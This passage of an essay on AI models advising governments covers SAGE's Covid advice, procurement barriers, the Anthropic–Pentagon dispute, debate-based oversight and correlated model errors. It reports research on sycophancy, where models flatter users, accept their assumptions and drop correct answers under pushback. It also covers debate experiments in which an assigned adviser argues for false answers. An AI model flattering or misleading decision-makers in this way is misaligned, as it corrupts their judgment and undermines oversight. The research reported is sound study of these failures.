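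Officially, SAGE was an arbiter. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) states that its role was to advise, not to make decisions or tell decision-makers what to do. But when Edmunds's committee put off modelling lockdowns because they seemed politically impossible, it narrowed the choice as an advocate would, unintentionally and without telling anyone. Hallett wants future advisory groups to offer a menu of options, which would move them towards brokering. SAGE's September shortlist was such a menu, but ministers adopted little of it. A menu helps decision-makers who already have some idea of what they want and what trade-offs they can accept.

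Ministers spoke as if scientists were making the decisions. They used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Johnson told the inquiry that a conversation with Whitty on 28 February had already shown him the limits of the phrase, because many of the decisions were moral and political, but the government kept using it. Critics object that the phrase implies that science alone settled matters and that there was only one scientific view to follow. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on political decision-making, described it as a shield that ministers used to hide their own part in unpopular decisions. Vallance wrote in his diary at the time that ministers were using him, Whitty and SAGE as "human shields".

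Some politicians defended the slogan. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, said that scientists offered advice and politicians then decided, so he saw no danger of the scientists bearing too much responsibility. Arlene Foster, then First Minister there, called it a comfort blanket for society, a way of making sure they were acting rationally. Frightened people may well have needed that comfort, and the slogan also put some pressure on ministers to listen. But for more than two months the public could not check what it meant, because the government did not publish SAGE's minutes until 29 May 2020. After that the government was far more open, and by the end of April 2021 it had released 684 papers and minutes, according to the UK Government's *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*. It did not publish the economic advice in the same way, so the public record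 made science seem to count for more than it did.

Research on evidence in policy has been moving away from the idea of "evidence-based policy", a term that became popular in the 1990s. *Science Advice in the UK* (Hopkins, Foxen and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with the newer "evidence-informed policy", in which research is one consideration among several. The newer term is more accurate, but it also makes it easier for a minister who never understood the evidence to claim that it informed her decision.

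### What carries over to an AI adviser

Some of what went wrong in 2020 happened because there were too few experts with too little time. University scientists were answering government questions on top of their usual jobs, often unpaid. An AI adviser is available at any hour, doesn't fall ill, and can explain doubling times as often as needed. SAGE's remit excluded economics, and the Treasury had nothing comparable, whereas a minister could ask one AI system about both hospital admissions and unemployment. Its economic estimates might be poor, since much of what the Treasury lacked was data rather than effort. But even a rough estimate of the cost of doing nothing would have improved the paper that went to Sunak in September.

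The problems of aims and understanding would be almost the same with an AI adviser. If it doesn't know what ministers are willing to do, it will have to guess, as Edmunds did, or list every possibility and leave them to sort through the list. Ministers may also forget what it explains. Johnson had two of the country's best explainers at hand, and he still forgot some of what they taught him by the next session.

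Human advisers also hold an official position and attend meetings, which mattered more in 2020 than an organisation chart would suggest. Vallance could tell when the prime minister had stopped following a graph, and explain it again. He also began the process that led to the publication of SAGE's minutes. Ferguson had no position in Downing Street, but he could still decide that his message was not getting through and send it to someone who had one. An AI system that answers questions does none of this unless somebody has given it the access and the permission, so if nobody in the cabinet asks about the farms, it cannot raise the subject through a colleague.

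Finally, Vallance and Whitty had to answer for their advice, at press conferences during the crisis and at the inquiry afterwards. They had reputations to lose, which gave ministers some reason to trust them, and they could object in public when ministers misused their names. An AI adviser can't lose its job or reputation in the same way, although the company that built it might. Its records could be more complete than Vallance's diary, if the government keeps them. But a minister can deflect blame by saying that she is following the AI, which won't object.

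## Getting access to AI advice and putting the right question

In 2020, British ministers could telephone Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, for advice. An official who wants advice from a leading AI model needs a contract with its supplier, a computer system that security staff have approved, permission to show the model the relevant files, and enough skill to use it. Governments often lack at least one of these. Even when they have all four, officials can get poor advice if they ask for it in the wrong way.

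### From the supplier to the official's desk

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives the fullest account of the obstacles to access, drawing on interviews with US federal technologists and agencies' own lists of what they use AI for. A cloud service normally has to pass FedRAMP, a federal security programme built around one large package of documents at the start. The system also needs an "authority to operate" from the agency, which follows a security assessment at a single point in time. A major change usually triggers another assessment. These rules suit software that seldom changes, but AI suppliers release new models every few months, so by the time an agency approves one, a much better one may already be on sale. Agencies also start preparing budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so they have to guess what AI they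 will want and what it will cost.

Data rules are a separate obstacle. A minister can open a commercial chatbot on her phone, but she may not be allowed to give it the laboratory results. The ministry's approved system may accept the results but run an older model. She must then choose between the best model with a partial account of the problem and a weaker model with the whole file. It isn't obvious which will advise her better. In the influenza case, much depends on facts found only in the file, such as which farms have tested positive.

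Some governments avoid this by running open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on machines they control. This keeps their data in-house and makes them less dependent on any one vendor, but they need their own equipment and staff. According to the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), only 13 of 36 national governments in this group of mostly rich countries report using specialised AI chips, although many of the others can rent computing power. Only 21 have central support for agencies that want to buy AI.

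Specialists are scarce too. Brookings counted more than 56,000 federal job listings for technical staff since 2016, of which just over 1,600 mentioned AI. Since the start of 2025, only 160 listings have been for full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise. The Biden administration began a hiring drive in 2023. Many of the recruits were still on probation when the Trump administration cut the workforce, which made them easy to dismiss, but nobody knows how many left.

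Contractors fill part of the gap. They helped build 72% of the AI uses that agencies have fully deployed and described in enough detail. Cohen and Levinthal's doubts about bought expertise apply here, since an agency with no specialists has trouble telling whether a contractor's system is any good.

### What governments use AI for

Nearly every government in the OECD's survey uses AI for something, but far fewer use it to make policy.

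| Area of government | Countries using AI, 2023 edition | Countries using AI, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the areas below | – | 35 of 36 (97%) |
| Internal processes | 23 of 33 (70%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| Public services | 22 of 33 (67%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Policymaking | 11 of 33 (33%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Oversight and accountability | not measured | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The 2025 edition covers 2023 and 2024, so it misses almost two years of rapid change. The United States and Germany did not take part. A country counts as a user if it reports even one system, so the 97% figure is a very weak measure of how much governments use AI.

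The policymaking figure may overstate how many governments get strategic advice from AI. The OECD's example of AI in policymaking is Parlex, a British research assistant that searches what members of parliament have said on a subject. It helps officials prepare a minister for a debate, but it doesn't tell her what to do. If other countries' entries resemble Parlex, fewer than 13 governments had an official system for strategic advice. Some officials may have been asking chatbots for advice on their own, which a survey of governments would not record.

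The use of generative AI, the kind that writes text, follows the same pattern. Twenty of the 36 countries use it to support staff with tasks such as drafting and search, 15 to produce reports or summaries that inform decisions, and 13 to help draft policy documents. Nesta, a British innovation foundation that has been developing AI tools for policymakers, likewise observes that early efforts mostly tackled single tasks such as editing text. Individuals can do these tasks alone, without their department having to change how it works.

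Using AI to draft and summarise teaches officials something about where a model goes wrong, but gives them little practice in weighing strategic advice. They can check a summary against the original report, but they have no such document for checking advice on whether to kill every flock in the country. Only 13 OECD countries offer staff any training in using AI for policymaking, while 28 teach the practical use of AI tools.

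Reported AI use has grown faster in the US federal government, but it is very uneven across agencies. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, five times as many as in 2023. Five large agencies accounted for over half of them. The average large agency reported 211 uses, and the average small one reported five. Among the uses for which Brookings had data on their stage of development, nearly 60% were still pilots or had not yet started. The counts are rough because some offices listed ordinary statistical software as AI and others didn't. They also exclude the Defense Department and some intelligence agencies, which probably account for much of the strategic use.

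### The adoption gap

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that the US government is falling behind the private sector in its use of AI, and that this will become dangerous. Vaintrob expects most of the causes to persist: specialists are scarce, procurement is convoluted, computer systems are old, and officials who try something new take a risk for little reward. Meanwhile, companies that use AI well earn money and gain experience, which makes further adoption easier. Vaintrob adds that if AI progress accelerates, even a constant delay in adoption will leave the government further behind in capability over time.

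Whether this last point is true depends on how we measure it. Suppose that the capability of the best AI doubles every year and that the government is always two years behind. If the best system has capability 2^t in year t, the government's has 2^(t−2). The difference between them is three-quarters of 2^t, which doubles every year, but the ratio stays the same because the government's system always has a quarter of the best system's capability. For advice, the two-year delay matters more than either the difference or the ratio. A government that needs an adviser of a certain quality has to wait two years longer for it, and the harm depends on whether the problem arrives in the meantime.

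The evidence that government is behind has also become weaker since Vaintrob wrote. Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports a Gallup survey from the last quarter of 2025 in which 43% of American public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, compared with 41% in the private sector. Private-sector staff were still ahead on frequent use, by 25% to 21%. Government also has more desk jobs, where AI use is highest, so with similar overall use it is probably still somewhat behind comparable private employers. Vaintrob's main concern, though, is whether institutions rebuild their work around AI, and the share of employees who use it doesn't measure that.

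Vaintrob gives three reasons for governments to adopt AI steadily now. Without it, they may be unable to respond to fast-moving problems that AI itself causes. They may also lose power to companies and other groups that do use it. Most relevant here, a government that adopts AI slowly today may adopt it in a rush later. If pressure to automate builds until there is a crisis or a conspicuous failure, agencies may cut corners on security and testing. By then the systems will be more capable and act more on their own, so installing them untested will be more dangerous. There may also be fewer suppliers, which would leave the government with less bargaining power.

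This could happen on a small scale in the invented cabinet. If the agriculture ministry has no approved system on the Monday, somebody will be tempted to paste the laboratory results into a private AI account. Vaintrob suggests preparing teams of outside AI experts who could join a government in an emergency. They would help, but wouldn't know the ministry's routines or whom to ask when they arrived.

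A critic could reply that a ministry that sends its analysis through one company's model may stop employing people who could do the work without it, and may then be unable to leave that company or regulate it firmly. Vaintrob accepts much of this. She acknowledges that growing reliance could weaken the government's oversight of AI companies, that whoever controls the systems could shape what those systems do, and that steady adoption could make officials careless about the risks. She therefore favours measures that make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring specialists and letting one agency reuse another's security approval.

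I think this answer works for a government with specialists who can test rival products and move work from one to another. A ministry without such specialists will tend to adopt AI in the way the critic fears, because it has to take the supplier's word for most things. The shortage of specialists is therefore a reason to hire them before buying much AI, rather than to put off both.

### When the government and the supplier fall out

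A dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, shows how quickly access can change. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the department refused to accept these limits. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately and, PBS reported, gave the Defense Department six months to remove them from military platforms. The government also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from defence contracts.

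On the next working Monday, the State, Treasury and Health departments told their staff to stop using Claude, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). The State Department moved its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude's training data ran to June 2025 and GPT-4.1's only to May 2024. GPT-4.1's training data therefore missed events such as the American presidential election of November 2024, which diplomats would have had to supply themselves.

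Two courts have since disagreed about the designation, under different statutes. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record of reasons "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that the judge found unlawful retaliation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

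The matter is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

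The appeals court's reasons matter to any government that takes advice from a private company's model. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied on Claude's refusal to answer some questions from researchers at a government agency, and on Anthropic's statement that an operation the department might carry out would break its terms of use. The judges did not require hostile intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after installation. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

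Even if Anthropic's limits are reasonable, they create a difficulty for the department, because a cabinet does not want to discover during an emergency that its adviser won't discuss part of the problem. But it was the government that took Claude away from its own diplomats, most of whom had no part in the quarrel. Even a good procurement office cannot prevent a supplier's terms or a president's order from interrupting access.

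Rival suppliers made the interruption less serious than it might have been. StateChat kept working with an older model, and Nextgov/FCW reported in July that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users. The agencies mainly lost quality and the time their staff had spent adapting tools to one model. A government that relied on a single adviser much better than the alternatives would lose far more.

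### Leaders who ask for themselves

Leaders can consult AI without waiting for an approved system. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used AI services, including ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat, for a second opinion. He asked what others had done and whether he should think the complete opposite. Critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. His spokesman replied that he did not share sensitive information and used the answers only as a rough guide.

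Both statements may be true, but together they limit how useful the advice could have been. A chatbot given no confidential information about a decision can offer general arguments and examples from other countries, which are useful to a politician surrounded by people who agree with him. Nobody has shown that these changed a particular decision, and Kristersson did not claim they had.

In March 2025, *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain some of the questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. He had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what scientific terms such as "quantum" meant. His department said that his use of ChatGPT did not replace the comprehensive advice he received from officials. Only the question about businesses was close to policy, and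 there Kyle was seeking an explanation rather than a recommendation.

The United Arab Emirates has announced the most extensive formal role for an AI adviser. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, and of the boards of federal bodies and state companies. It was to analyse decisions as they were being made and give technical advice, which would make it an AI adviser in the full sense. But the cabinet deliberates in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether its members follow, dispute or ignore the system's advice.

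These cases show that leaders are willing to ask AI for advice, but they are much weaker evidence about whether leaders use it, since a politician may mention AI to look modern or keep quiet about it to avoid ridicule.

### How the question changes the answer

In asking about small businesses, Kyle assumed that they were slow to adopt AI. A good adviser might have first checked whether they were. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, often accept users' assumptions, and they are prone to sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear.

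In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested how a user's wording affects sycophancy. They put the same content to models as questions and as statements, and found that models were substantially more sycophantic in response to statements. The effect grew as users sounded more certain, and it was stronger when they wrote in the first person. A minister who opens with "I am convinced that a cull is unnecessary" does all three, and is likely to get a more sycophantic answer than one who asks whether a cull is necessary. Telling a model to turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

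In another experiment, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEPHANT*, gave 11 models moral conflicts described from one party's point of view and then from the other's. In 48% of cases the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. If something similar happened when the agriculture and health ministries each consulted the same system before a cabinet meeting, both ministers could arrive with an analysis that supports them. Policy disputes differ from personal quarrels, though, and a model may answer more consistently about virology than about who is at fault in a quarrel.

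Users can also get a model to change its answer by disputing it. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked three models questions in mathematics and medicine and then disputed the replies. They classed 58% of cases as sycophantic, but this includes the 44% in which the model changed a wrong answer to a right one. It changed a right answer to a wrong one in about 15%. Somebody can check the answer in mathematics, but a minister who argues an AI adviser out of recommending a cull can't tell whether she has corrected a mistake or pressured it into dropping good advice.

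Wording matters even when the user reveals no preference. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. Unlike the people, most of the models were biased towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice could flip when the researchers reversed the question. "Should we order the cull?" and "Should we hold off from the cull?" ask for the same decision, but a model with this bias would answer "no" to both. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did, which is worrying if they are used for advice in emergencies.

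*Wait, That's Not an Option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions, some of them medical, in which every listed answer was wrong. Models trained to follow instructions often picked one anyway. An official who asks an AI adviser to choose between a national cull and closer monitoring may likewise get a well-argued case for one of them and hear nothing about vaccinating the birds.

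All these experiments used models that now have more capable successors, and suppliers have been working on the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT days after releasing it, because it flattered users too much. The company later said that its GPT-5 model gave sycophantic replies in under 6% of its targeted tests, down from 14.5%. The rates in the older experiments are therefore a poor guide to a system that a cabinet might buy today. But a supplier's own tests cover only the kinds of flattery it thought to look for, and there is a commercial reason for the problem to persist. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. Participants rated sycophantic answers as better and placed more trust in the model that gave them, even though those answers left them more convinced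 that they were right in a quarrel.

Governments could also introduce this flaw themselves. Nesta reports a workshop suggestion that departments create AI profiles of their ministers' preferences and use them for a first review of proposed policies. This would save officials from writing papers that a minister is sure to reject, but her preferences would shape the advice before she had read any of it.

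### Rewriting a brief

Suppose that in the influenza case an official in the agriculture ministry writes the question, knowing what his minister would like to hear:

> The cabinet is inclined to reject slaughtering every commercial flock, which would ruin thousands of farming families over a virus that has never spread between people. Explain why closer monitoring is the proportionate response, and draft lines for the minister.

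In this brief, the official states a preference, describes one side's losses but not the other's, and names only two options. Most importantly, the official asks the model to defend a decision, which turns a strategic question into a drafting task. A model that replies with a persuasive case for monitoring has done what the official asked. Some of what looks like sycophancy is therefore the model following instructions, and a less sycophantic model would not fix it.

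A more neutral brief might read:

> A strain of avian influenza is circulating on commercial poultry farms. The farm and laboratory data are attached. Ministers want to prevent a human pandemic, and to protect farmers' livelihoods and the food supply. They have not agreed how much of one aim to give up for the other, so show how your answer depends on this. The decision is due on Monday, and the ministry's slaughter contracts lapsed in March and need renewing. The options so far are closer monitoring, culling flocks on infected and neighbouring farms, vaccinating flocks, and culling all commercial flocks. Add any serious option that is missing. Estimate the costs and the chance of a pandemic under each option, and say how uncertain you are. Recommend an option, say what evidence would change your mind, and give the strongest case against your recommendation.

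The second brief takes longer to write, mostly because someone has to find out what ministers want. SAGE's modellers never got a clear answer to that question in early 2020. Here the official admits that ministers have not decided, which is more useful to an adviser than pretending they have.

When an AI is asked to show how its answer depends on the aims, it can reply with a simple formula. Let p be the chance of a pandemic if the government only monitors, r the fraction of that chance which a full cull would remove, L the loss from a pandemic, and C the cost of the cull. Compared with monitoring alone, the cull is worth its cost if p × r × L is greater than C, which means p must be greater than C/(rL). With invented figures of 2 billion for the cull and 500 billion for a pandemic, and a cull that halves the risk, the threshold for p is 0.8%. If the cull removes only a tenth of the risk,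 the threshold rises to 4%. The agriculture minister can still oppose the cull, but she now has to say which number she disputes, or that she thinks the farmers' losses should count for more.

A capable model can write a strong case against almost any recommendation, so a strong case is no evidence that the recommendation is wrong. Asking for the case against is useful when it turns up a specific claim that somebody can check within a few days, such as a laboratory result based on a single farm.

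Neutral wording is also partly a matter of opinion, and whoever writes the brief has some power over the answer. The agriculture ministry may think its first version was fair. The cabinet could therefore let the health ministry write its own brief, give both to the same system, and compare the results. Asking SAGE everything twice would have exhausted its scientists, but an AI adviser can answer a second time with almost no extra work. If the two recommendations differ, ministers should find out why before they act on either.

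## Judging advice one could not have produced

Suppose the cabinet must decide by Monday and sends the neutral brief to AI advisers from two companies. One recommends culling every commercial flock, and the other vaccinating the birds and watching the farms closely. Both analyses are forty pages long, cite laboratory studies and are well written, and no minister could have produced either.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/expert problem. A layperson hears two supposed experts contradict each other, has no opinion of her own on the subject that she trusts, and cannot become an expert before she has to choose. She could try to settle the virology herself, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, considers this very unpromising, because training gives the experts a large advantage. Goldman asks whether she can assess the experts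 instead, and lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

1. the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
2. the agreement of further experts with one side
3. appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Goldman had human experts in mind. With AI advisers, some of this evidence is much easier to collect, but some loses most of its value.

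### Arguments

Goldman calls a statement in an expert's argument exoteric if a layperson can check it and esoteric if she can't. In the influenza analysis, "the slaughter contracts lapsed in March" is exoteric for a minister, and "one more mutation would let this strain bind to human cells" is esoteric. An expert's conclusion depends mostly on esoteric statements, and a layperson is also poorly equipped to judge how strongly they support it. So she can rarely justify believing the conclusion just by following the argument.

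She can still learn something from how the dispute goes. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, that is some sign of who knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are much weaker signs, since people can acquire them without the knowledge. For AI models they are close to useless, because a model writes fluently whether or not it is right. That leaves the exchange of objections and replies, which researchers have studied as AI debate. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Researchers hope that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending it consistently.

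The early experiments created a knowledge gap by hiding a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters argued about a fictional passage that only they could read. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), language models argued before 30 human judges. Debate helped in both, but a well-chosen quotation from the passage can do much to settle that kind of question. The cabinet, by contrast, has the whole file but lacks the training to interpret it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When no text was hidden, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

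More recent experiments come closer to the cabinet's position. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about Covid-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. About half of the judges who had started out right changed their minds when the single adviser argued for the wrong answer.

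*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific topics. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and a single adviser again did not help. The gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people saw the same debate and their votes were weighted. That is mildly encouraging for bodies that decide as a group, such as cabinets.

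Both experiments make a single adviser look worse than an honest one would be. The researchers assigned its side without regard to the truth, so it was wrong about half the time. That suits their purpose, which is to learn whether people can supervise an AI they have no reason to trust. An honest adviser argues for what it has concluded. Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how their judges would have fared with one. Averaging over judges who began right and wrong, about 84% ended up right when the adviser was right, and about 38% when it was wrong. If the adviser is right a fraction q of the time, the share of judges who end up right is

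0.38 + 0.46q

With debate, 70% of judges end up right. A single adviser would produce a better result if its advice were right more than about 70% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, 79% of judges would end up right, though they would do better still by always following its advice. Debate is therefore most useful to a cabinet that has no idea how good its adviser is. The estimate assumes that people would respond to an honest adviser as they did in the experiment.

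A busy ministry might want a cheaper AI model to judge the debate for it. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not reliably make AI judges more accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may be chance. Debate may also help less as advisers improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four games in which debate did best of the methods tested, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

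In all these experiments, one debater argued for the correct answer. But the cabinet's two advisers may both be defending poor options, and they may disagree partly about how much the farmers' losses should count.

### Agreement

If two advisers disagree, the obvious next step is to ask five more. Goldman shows when this helps. Suppose adviser X believes some hypothesis H, and adviser Y then agrees. Y's agreement adds evidence for H only if

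P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. A guru's blind follower agrees with him in either case, so both probabilities equal 1 and the follower's opinion adds nothing, however reliable the guru is.

AI models don't follow one another in this way, but they may fail the same condition for other reasons. Their developers train them on much of the same public text, with similar methods and similar human feedback. If that text contains a common misconception about avian influenza, several models may have learned it.

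*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes, covering over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed on a wrong answer more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

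Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Their errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.56. A standard formula converts n judges with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Three models from three rival companies supplied about as much information as one and a half independent models would. Each was right about 92% of the time. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 98% of the time, but a majority vote of these three models was right 93% of the time.

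*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen had the right answer. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Some of this overlap arises because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. If the answer key is wrong, good models will also be marked wrong on the same questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found confident mistakes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models shared, and lists flawed questions among the possible explanations. But whatever the reason models favor the same wrong answers, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

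*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that three older models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had a correlation of 0.77, and concludes that the models work as a single oracle with noise. The figure deserves less weight than it might seem to, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome coded as 0 or 1, so any two forecasters' errors contain the same outcome. Two forecasters who independently pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1 share no misconceptions, but on questions that resolve "yes" half the time, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast a variance of 1/12, which gives a correlation of (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12).

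Voting can still help. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which combining AI models improves accuracy to the extent that their errors differ. The limit it identifies is the cases where every model gives the same wrong answer, which nobody can detect from how much the models agree. Models from different families can also make the same errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor model from another family shared no fewer mistakes with the model whose work it might replace. Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by adding weaker models to six strong ones, but the larger group's vote was slightly less accurate than a vote among only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

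Disagreement between AI advisers is more useful to ministers than agreement. If one model recommends a cull and another recommends vaccination, someone can look for the claim they disagree about. Ministers learn only a little more from five models that recommend a cull than from one. They would learn more from an adviser who reached an opinion in a different way, such as a virologist who has grown the strain in a laboratory.

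### Appraisals and interests

A minister choosing between two surgeons can look at their qualifications. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a score on one of hundreds of tests, but a score supports narrower conclusions than a human credential does. Someone who has qualified as a vet can almost certainly also tell a sick hen from a healthy one and knows when to call a colleague, whereas a model can pass the same examinations without having those abilities.

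Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because an examiner certifies people who know what the examiner believes to be true. Credentials therefore raise the same worry about independence, which matters in practice when one AI model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when the judge makes the same mistake. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. A government that used last year's model to examine this year's would tend to miss the improvement.

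Independent institutes that test models are a better source, but a cabinet still has to decide which institute to believe. The institutes can usually test models only on questions with known answers, and most strategic questions don't have them.

Interests are often easier for a layperson to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of cancer drug studies, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI adviser on poultry looks good by this standard, because its supplier probably has no stake in chickens, unlike the agriculture ministry and the vets who work for the industry. But nearly every supplier has a stake in the regulation of AI, and often a similar one. Goldman points out that a bias across a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect, because the experts they would consult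 share it. Asking a rival company's model for a second opinion would not remove such a bias.

A model may also have picked up a tendency in training that serves nobody's interest, such as a tendency to give whatever answers its human raters happened to like. A minister can ask a consultant who else pays him, but she has no equivalent question that would reveal a tendency like this.

### Track records

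Goldman thinks that track records may be a layperson's best evidence about which experts to trust. They help because a statement that only experts can assess today can sometimes be checked by anyone later. Almost nobody can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. A layperson who sees somebody repeatedly get such predictions right has good reason to trust the next one, even if she doesn't know how they make them.

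AI advisers now have a public record of this kind. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems ("bots") and professional human forecasters give probabilities for the same events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average score per question of a team of the best bots against a team of professionals. A negative score means the professionals won.

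| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the latest season is far too small to distinguish from luck. As recently as February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI had matched "superforecasters", the most accurate people in earlier forecasting research.

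Parity here means that nobody has detected a difference, which is weaker than showing there isn't one. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot last summer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches. Winners also attract more attention than losers. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months, but many others must have lost similar stakes, and his firm missed the top five in the Metaculus Cup.

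Even with these cautions, a government would be wrong to ignore AI forecasts about the next few months. The deferral argument's second premise, that AI advisers will analyse decisions better than people do, looks close to true for such questions.

### How many decisions a record needs

The cabinet wants to know which of its two advisers gives better strategic advice. Suppose that one is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, and that each recommendation eventually proves right or wrong. A standard formula gives the number of independent results needed from each adviser to tell them apart:

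n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

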